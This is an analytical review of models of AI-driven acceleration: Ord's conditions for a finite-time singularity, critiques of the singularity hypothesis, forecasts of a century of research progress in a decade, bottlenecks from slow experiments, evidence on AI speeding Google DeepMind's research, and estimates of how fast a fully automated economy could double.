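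An equation of this form could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' work, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil, who thought a mathematical infinity unlikely, had defended the same formula in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. He compared knowledge to the internet. When the number of users doubles, the internet serves twice as many people, but in his view its value to each of them rises only a little.

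Kurzweil also derived double-exponential growth in another way, by assuming that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate. Sandberg sees no clear reason why growing knowledge should not speed up the growth of those resources too. If it did, the model would reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord admits that *A* log *A* is a narrow target. Duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth below it. If AI progress were continuous, super-exponential growth without an infinity would be little more than a curiosity.

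### Why the length of each round matters

Progress through a feedback loop comes in discrete steps, because each AI system must be built before it can improve the next. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI development could take months or years.

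Suppose *A* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. If the growth is continuous, *A* becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If AI developers instead complete one round a year and add *A*² each time, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is still super-exponential, but *A* cannot become infinite in a finite number of finite steps. Even if each round added an exponential function of *A*, *A* would be finite at every date.

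An infinity therefore requires infinitely many rounds within a finite time. Ord's singularity theorem states that *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times (the lengths of the rounds) add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps. It is much harder to meet than the second. Suppose that the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. The improvements are enormous, but the rounds take infinite time in total, so *A* never becomes infinite. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ of a year, both conditions hold and *A* becomes infinite even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

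Ord's result still holds if companies work on many overlapping improvements instead of finishing one round before starting another. He also considers a continuous equation in which the speed of progress depends on AI's capability a fixed time earlier. Growth can then be super-exponential, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time, however short the delay.

### Solomonoff's example with a minimum round

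In Solomonoff's example, as Ord retells it, each round of the self-improvement loop doubles computer speed. The rounds take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings happen as before, after 24, 36, 42, 45 and 46.5 months, and make computers 32 times as fast. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month. At month 47.5, half a month before the original model reaches infinity, computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month.

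| Shortest possible round | Speed after 48 months | Speed after 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | no value |
| One week | 256 times | about 10¹⁸ times |
| One month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| Six months | 16 times | 64 times |
| One year | 8 times | 16 times |

The minimum makes little difference for the first three and a half years unless it is very long, but it determines almost all progress afterwards. Even a minimum of a month allows growth of more than 4,000-fold a year.

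Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, included money in his version. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the computer science community stays the same size, and that a fixed yearly budget adds AI researchers to the community. If the budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices, the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. A tenth of that budget delays the infinity to 11.11 years, and a hundredth to 21.51 years. Solomonoff took such infinities as a sign that the equations break down. For the case with a tenth of the budget, he instead forecast that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

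Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main training process of an AI model takes months. Developers can improve the software around a model in seconds, but this software is only a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same.

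### Infinite on which scale?

A quantity can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a common engineering measure of reliability. A machine that fails on one task in 100 completes 100 tasks per failure on average, and one that fails on one in a million completes a million. If the second machine becomes perfectly reliable, the number becomes infinite, although its success rate has risen only from 99.9999 percent to 100 percent. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of scale.

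The same problem affects a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Tadepalli's estimate of how fast AI learns new research tasks comes from time horizons, so it may be too high if research requires abilities that METR's tasks don't test.

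Computing power and software efficiency are also imperfect measures. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make current methods equally good at work whose quality is hard to score. If he is right, the equation derived from Jones's model would describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, while some kinds of intelligence could improve much less. But Ord notes that AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, so the equation may underestimate what they could achieve.

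Some choices of scale change the apparent shape of growth but not whether it reaches infinity. Elo ratings in chess, for example, are based on the logarithm of a player's strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If those odds became infinite at a certain date, the Elo rating would too, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

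### From human speed to a plateau

Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do nearly all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the percentage growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, the room for improvement runs out and capability levels off.

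This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by about the same percentage. If each round added only a fixed amount, the third phase would be linear. The plateau could also come sooner, because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of that chip. Some subjects may also lack good training data. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well below the highest possible intelligence, and two explosions that started from different systems could stop at different levels.

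### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticizes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks its defenders need strong evidence for such unusual growth. He doubts that acceleration would last long enough to matter, whether or not it could make progress infinite, and gives several reasons to expect a slowdown.

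One difficulty is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry kept increasing its research as the productivity of that research fell 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the research problems and not from the people who work on them.

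But models like Jones's already include this effect. The outcome depends on its size, which the chip figures suggest can be fairly small. An 18-fold fall over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the last. If every doubling of chip performance had also doubled research labour, as in Solomonoff's model, labour would have grown much faster than the difficulty. This calculation ignores the rising cost of chip factories, which more researchers could not simply replace.

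The same point holds more generally in economists' models. In a discussion of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one commenter pointed out that growth models in which AI restores the feedback loop between output and workers predict hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns. Another replied that the paper presents diminishing returns only as one of five reasons for doubt, not as decisive.

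Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and any of them could hold up the loop. Another commenter on Harris's summary replied that AI developers can often work around a shortage, for example by inventing methods that need less data. The limit also rises as the slow part shrinks, to a hundredfold if only one-hundredth of the process can't be sped up. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks, which is Tadepalli's second condition, but his model covers research tasks, not factory construction.

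Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. The chess example is weak, because a linear gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. But this doesn't show which scale matters for designing better AI, so the argument isn't decisive for either side.

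Much may depend on whether extra computing power has to make one AI system smarter or can run more copies of it. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper written with Tom Davidson in response to such criticism, prompted an exchange on this question. A critic noted that ChatGPT needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. The reply was that copies of an AI researcher could work on different problems, and that a company able to copy Ava, an imaginary star engineer, might prefer more Avas to its next-best applicants. The critic accepted this for a few copies but expected a company full of Avas to share all her blind spots, which would mean a low λ in Jones's equation.

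To support the idea of a singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a more intelligent designer can always build a proportionally more intelligent machine. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement.

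He finds a similar weakness in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Harris says Bostrom argued partly from the claim that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months, when that effort had actually grown enormously.

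Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad's objection to evidence from a single period. The blow-up condition depends on every level of *A* up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an infinity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third may look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, growth never reaches infinity. This is also a problem for Jafari and his colleagues, who propose testing for runaway growth by estimating the exponent from records of AI progress. A high exponent would be a warning, but it wouldn't show how long the acceleration could last.

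Some defenders have responded by arguing for a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and finds the weak version much easier to defend, yet nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which responds to the same criticism, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI in important ways. Ord gives an example of how little acceleration this would take. If AI made AI research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

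## How much faster could research and invention become?

AI research needs little besides computers and people, so it may be unusually easy to speed up. Medicine, engineering and physics also need laboratories, patients and large machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless argue that technology as a whole would make a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers. Their case that AI research effort will grow enormously is stronger than their case that the extra thinking would produce new technology at that pace.

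### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse convey the scale by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 at ten times its real speed. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thinking would not speed up along with technology, so they also imagine the real century with everyone awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

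The forecast starts from what they call AI research effort, the amount of useful research thinking that all AI systems do. They measure it by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. In early 2025, two trends were driving it up:

- The cost of running an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) cost $20 with a leading model in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model did it for $0.04.
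- The computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Together, these trends allow 25 times as many equally capable AI systems each year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human effort because they divide its yearly growth of 2,400 percent by 4 percent. Comparing yearly percentages exaggerates the gap. AI effort doubles in about two and a half months and human effort in about 18 years, so the ratio is closer to 80. The choice of measure affects their claim that total research effort would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. If the doubling time became 100 times as long, AI effort would grow by only 3.3 percent a year, which is slower than human effort grows now.

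The 25-fold figure is also uncertain. It assumes that running costs fall in line with growth in effective training compute, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. A footnote in the paper gives a less favourable rule, in which a tenfold increase in effective training compute cuts the cost of running an equally capable system by a factor of only about three. Under that rule, AI effort would grow about eightfold a year.

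The argument can hold even if growth is much slower than either figure. In the conservative scenario, AI matches the total human research effort only after training runs have stopped growing for lack of power, and AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own software. Better algorithms then add a factor of 2.5 a year and more hardware a factor of 2, for combined growth of 5-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion for this scenario, but the factors in its table multiply to ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, growth continues at 25-fold a year, or about 100-trillion-fold over the decade.

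The decade in question begins soon after AI matches human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will likely reach that point within two decades of 2025, and that the extra research may take a few more years to affect technology. They consider a century of progress in that decade "more likely than not", assuming AI developers do not agree to slow down.

### Ideas get harder to find

MacAskill and Moorhouse use Jones's growth equation to convert research effort into technological progress. They set λ, the exponent that accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, to 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast.

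The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated β, the exponent for harder ideas, by comparing research effort with progress in the whole economy. They estimated that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. From this kind of evidence they put β at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. With these values, each time technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep it improving at the same percentage rate.

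MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Under their equation, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year raises productivity by 1.25 percent a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. To get the same increase in a decade, research effort has to double roughly every year, reaching about a thousand times its starting level. The conservative scenario far exceeds this, and they calculate that it would raise productivity about 50-fold, or more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

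Diminishing returns therefore do not refute the forecast. But the ratio λ/β is about 0.3, far below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. In this model, technological progress speeds up only because the supply of AI researchers grows so fast, and it would slow again once that supply stopped growing.

Even if the forecast is right, most of the progress that ever happens might not come soon after superintelligence. Nearly all the thinking that machines ever do might take place later, and even a constant number of AI systems could keep finding better ways to use their time. Under the equation, if research effort stays constant, technology eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β, which is about 0.42. After 1,000 years of such research, technology would be nearly seven times as advanced as after ten.

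Growth cannot continue at today's rate forever. After 10,000 years at 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 10¹⁹ times the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. But it doesn't follow that nearly all progress would happen in the first few decades after a singularity. That would require the limits of technology to be close enough for the first superintelligent systems to reach quickly.

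### A narrower forecast and a larger number

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. Amodei calls this a "compressed 21st century". Progress in these fields would be 5 to 20 times as fast, depending on which ends of the two ranges one combines.

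In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives much larger numbers, but they count AI agents rather than discoveries. He thinks the number of agents as capable as today's could grow more than 1,000-fold by 2030 and more than a billion-fold within a decade. According to the Russian news report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), these are his more cautious figures, which allow for physical and economic limits.

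*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation behind such numbers. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in computing hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. Even if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI task would fall about fourfold a year. A task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

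More agents do not produce proportionally more research. According to HeadTopics' *ジェネワイン氏が警鐘*, a Japanese news report, Genewein considers the billion-fold increase realistic but not guaranteed, and early experiments suggest that each additional agent contributes less as a group grows. More advanced systems may also need so much computing power that developers can run far fewer of them. A billion copies of an agent also might not solve a problem that needs an ability the original lacks. *Что будет после AGI* reports that researchers disagree about whether current designs can learn to form fundamentally new concepts.

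### The slowest work sets a ceiling

Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine for thinking and one for experiments. If AI does the thinking a thousand times as fast, that part takes a little over three days. But the experiments still take a year, so the whole project is only 9.9 times as fast.

In general, let *f* be the share of time that goes into work nobody can speed up, and let *s* be the speed-up of everything else. Then

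total speed-up = 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, the total approaches 1/*f* but never exceeds it. In the example, *f* is 0.1 and *s* is 1,000, so the total is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors.

| Share that cannot be sped up | Total speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If the rest is 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
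|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A field can make a century of progress in a decade only if more than 90 percent of its present work can be sped up. A 20-fold speedup, the upper end of Amodei's range, requires more than 95 percent.

The formula also implies that once thinking is very fast, a research organization gains most from faster or fewer experiments. In the ten-year project, thinking a million times as fast instead of a thousand would raise the total speed-up only from 9.9 to 10.0, while halving the time for experiments would raise it from 9.9 to 19.6. The share *f* could therefore fall as organizations find ways to shorten experiments or run fewer of them.

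### Mathematics can move faster than medicine

Mathematicians do not need to wait for cells to grow or machines to be built. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. AI also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

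The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and many of the manuscripts are in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so even checking need not wait for people. A few famous proofs show that AI can make major advances in a field where *f* may be close to zero, but they don't measure how much mathematics as a whole has sped up. Some software work is similar, because programmers can test code immediately by running it. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-assisted project that translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in less than two weeks.

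Biology depends much more on physical processes. McCarty describes a procedure that molecular biologists use in almost every experiment, in which they copy a piece of DNA and insert it into cells. It takes up to a week because it has several steps that each last between a few hours and a day. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under good conditions, but human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

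Intelligence cannot simply replace this work, because biologists do not yet know enough to predict the results. McCarty gives the example of moving a plant gene into *E. coli*. Nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein, so researchers have to test it. Experiments also fail for reasons that no theory would suggest. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was interfering with its reaction.

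Some delays come after the laboratory work. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years. Engineers who need a material to last for decades can age samples faster with heat or strong light, but then have to show that real ageing works the same way. Particle physicists may need a new accelerator to test a theory. Institutions also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on authorizing the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced.

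MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a slow field need not hold back the average. They argue that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could produce a century's worth of development even with no progress in medicine or particle physics. This is reasonable if one counts discoveries, but it works less well for the productivity measure in their own calculation, because a field can become less important to the economy as it improves. Farming became far more productive, but people did not want proportionally more food, and farming now makes up less than 1 percent of the US economy. Similarly, a thousandfold increase in theorems might do little for overall productivity if most people needed better medicine and cheaper housing.

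### Weak links

Economists call an input a weak link if a shortage of it limits production however much there is of everything else. In models of AI by Jones and co-authors, automation makes some tasks extremely cheap, but production increasingly depends on the weak links, which are the tasks that remain slow. AI can still raise growth a great deal, but more slowly than the speed of the automated tasks would suggest.

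MacAskill and Moorhouse treat physical work more optimistically. Labour accounts for about 70 percent of US research spending, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3. They combine the two with a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which research effort is proportional to *C*⁰·⁷*P*⁰·³, where *C* is the amount of thinking and *P* is the amount of physical input. Under this formula, increasing *C* always increases research effort, without limit, even if *P* stays fixed.

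That choice of formula affects the forecast more than almost any number in it. The table shows the results when thinking grows a thousandfold and physical input stays constant. Every row starts from the same 70–30 split. The last column applies the exponent of 0.75 for duplicated work but does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

| How thinking and physical work combine | Research effort | Speed of progress |
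|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | 700 times | 136 times |
| Cobb–Douglas | 126 times | 38 times |
| Both are steps that must follow each other | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Fixed proportions | no change | no change |

The third row uses the bottleneck formula with *f* equal to 0.3. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that physical limits raise the amount of thinking needed for an immediate tenfold speed-up by a factor of only 3.7, and they allow for a factor of 10 to be cautious. But if research worked as in the third row, no amount of thinking could produce a tenfold speed-up without more laboratories.

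Spending shares cannot show which row is right, because they reflect how research organizations combine people and equipment at present prices, and no organization has yet had a thousand times as much thinking as its equipment could support. Even for AI research, the estimates Tadepalli reviewed vary widely. The right row probably also differs between fields, with theoretical physics nearer the top of the table and drug trials nearer the bottom.

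### Ways around slow experiments

Researchers can sometimes replace an experiment with a simulation. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that older experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. They add that its predictions leave out some properties that matter for drugs, and that its largest contributions are probably still to come. So AI can nearly remove one slow step from research, but the other steps in developing a drug remain.

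AlphaFold could learn from a large collection of protein structures that experimenters had already measured, but most of biology has no comparable dataset. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a virtual cell, a computer model that would predict how a living cell behaves. McCarty thinks they cannot succeed by computation alone, because existing methods measure only a small fraction of a cell's molecules at a time and mostly give still pictures of a changing system. Biologists first need to run more experiments to build better simulations, which would then reduce the number of experiments needed later.

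Another option is to run many experiments at once. Suppose a team has to test 1,000 compounds, and each test takes a week. With enough equipment, the team can finish in a week. But if each batch has to build on the results of the last, ten batches take ten weeks, however much equipment there is. AI could then help by choosing tests well enough that three batches are enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI systems doing the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most informative experiments and analyse the results. They also expect abundant AI labour to give investors a strong reason to pay for more laboratories and, later, robots to run them.

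In a footnote, they consider what happens if AI researchers take on the easily divided work first, leaving less for each researcher added later. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They admit that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" on this assumption. The case is weaker still over the whole decade, since effort would reach that level only at the end. If effort grew by the same percentage each year, the average speed-up would be about sevenfold, which gives 70 years of progress.

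Experimenters can also speed up the slow steps. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*, and McCarty suggests this could save a day or two in some experiments. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has levelled off or risen since 2020. He thinks another hundredfold fall could be one of the best ways to speed up biology. But cheaper DNA does not shorten the years a patient must spend in a trial.

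These methods could plausibly make research several times faster on average in many laboratory sciences, and much faster where good simulations exist. A tenfold average across all technology is harder to support, because slow work would have to shrink to less than a tenth of the total in most economically important fields. Many of the largest gains would also depend on building laboratories and robots faster, as well as thinking faster.

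### How much is AI speeding up research now?

Google DeepMind looked for signs of acceleration in its own work and published the results in October 2026, in a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The company found no significant speed-up of the AI research process as a whole, and rated the risk of one as low so far. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, describes three kinds of evidence.

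The company surveyed 12 of its senior managers and specialists, who said people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why a training run had gone wrong. This is a small sample from one company, though the respondents know the work well.

AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code. Between April and September, the share of proposed code changes that staff handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5 to 11.9 percent, but a person still had to correct or contribute to the other 88 percent or so. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

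An index of AI models' performance on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

AI can write a large share of code without speeding up research much. If writing code took 40 percent of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would become only 1.7 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people spent part of the saved time checking the AI's code. Argon's reported use inside the company suggests that AI labour is becoming valuable. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement and AI for science, described a moment when the team that refines trained models stops asking for more chips and asks for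 a larger allowance of Argon. He took this as a sign that the feedback loop was gaining speed.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made the stronger claim to the *Financial Times* that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that this was driving the recent leap in his company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Neither article gives a number for the speed-up.

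His remarks may be consistent with the October report, because they came several weeks later and also covered newer models, including Neon, which Google released in November. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, was spending around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and other projects in 2026, so better models could have come from more computing power as well as from AI's own contributions. An index of model scores cannot separate these causes, because both raise it.

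An early speed-up would be hard to detect. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI may accelerate research while harder problems slow it down, and that small differences between the two rates are hard to measure at first but matter greatly later. The October results are therefore weak evidence against a large future acceleration. They are better evidence that, by September 2026, AI that wrote most of a leading laboratory's code had not made its research anywhere near ten times as fast.

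## How fast could a fully automated industry copy itself?

If machines did all the industrial work people now do, the number of factories and machines could double every one to two years with present production methods. This estimate is based on government data on what industries buy and own. Doubling in weeks or days would require new kinds of machines and power systems, some of which exist only as designs. Both estimates assume full automation and don't include the likelihood of achieving it.

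### A two-sector economy

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and robots, which count as machines, do all the work. One machine in a steelworks produces 4 tonnes of steel a year. One machine in an assembly plant builds 2 new machines a year, each from 2 tonnes of steel, so it uses the output of one steelworks machine. An economy with 100 machines therefore grows fastest with 50 in each. The steelworks produce 200 tonnes of steel a year, and the assembly plants turn it into 100 new machines.

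Assembling a machine takes half a year of one machine's work, and making the steel for it takes another half-year. A machine thus needs one year to replace itself, and the growth rate *g* is

*g* = 1/(½ + ½) = 1 per year

If each new machine starts working immediately, growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in 0.69/*g* years, or a little over eight months. This pace of growth is called the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

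Suppose the ore gets worse, and a machine in the steelworks produces only 2 tonnes a year. The steel for a new machine then takes a full year of work, and *g* falls to 1/(½ + 1), or 0.67. Steelmaking is half as productive, but growth slows by only a third because assembly is as fast as before. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, *g* falls by another 0.1. If people then take for their own use half of the new machines left after replacing the worn-out ones, *g* halves.

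Early growth also depends on how the machines are first divided between the sectors. With 80 machines in the steelworks and 20 in assembly, the original economy builds only 40 machines a year, while unused steel piles up. It has to put its new machines into assembly plants until the two sectors balance, and then it can grow at its full rate.

For a real economy with hundreds of sectors, the same reasoning gives the equation

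*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists how much each sector produces. *Ax* is what production uses up, such as the steel in a car, *Dx* is what replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. A computer can find the highest *g* that balances the equation and the mix of sectors that achieves it.

### Growth with the production methods of 2017

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, solved this equation for the US in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used 2017 government tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, along with companion data on their buildings and equipment. He assumed that machines do every job but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He left out foreign trade and, at first, all consumption. He also assumed that the economy already has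 the fastest-growing mix of sectors, with machinery at 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent and construction at almost 20 percent instead of 5 percent.

The doubling time depends heavily on how many hours plants run. The table gives doubling times in years, and each row includes one more cost than the row above it. "Emergency use" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, except for normal maintenance and cooling stops. In the last column, plants never stop.

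| Costs included | Current plant use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment only, with free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption at ordinary saving rates | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots add little to the doubling time if they are as cheap as Binder expects. A $30,000 robot that works almost around the clock replaces about $260,000 of human labour a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers.

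Human-sized robots still cost several times as much as that, and the computing figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Binder therefore also tried costs ten times as high, which lengthened the doubling time under emergency use from 0.9 to 1.5 years. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he says such an increase would not affect growth significantly, but this understates the effect, since the growth rate falls by about two-fifths. In a discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times as high could slow growth a lot, though he expects them to fall quickly.

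Declining metal ore grades would slow growth only slightly. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent, and further growth would require even poorer ore. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that this and similar changes for other ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

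Energy matters much more. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. When Binder assumed that other sources replaced all fossil fuels, the growth rate under emergency use fell from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The third row of the table is meant to cover both the switch to clean energy and poorer ores, but its growth rate of 0.70 is well above the nuclear and solar rates. The headline figure of 1.2 years therefore looks too short for an economy without fossil fuels. In a later essay, Binder put the doubling time of such an economy "closer to two years than one".

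Construction delays would slow growth without stopping it. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials wait an average of about half the construction time before the factory opens, because builders add them throughout the project. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Even with a two-year average wait for buildings, the economy in the second row of the table would double in about 1.4 years under emergency use.

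Consumption slows growth the most. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Using a standard economic model of how people trade consumption now against consumption later, Binder found that growth would be slightly more than half its maximum. This figure is uncertain because nobody has ever been able to save at such high returns. Binder expects competition between companies and between countries to increase saving.

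Other industrial countries give similar results. With free labour and current plant use, doubling times range from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 for Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have known problems. So the estimate of one to two years does not depend on anything peculiar to the United States, though it does assume that machines can run all of these industries.

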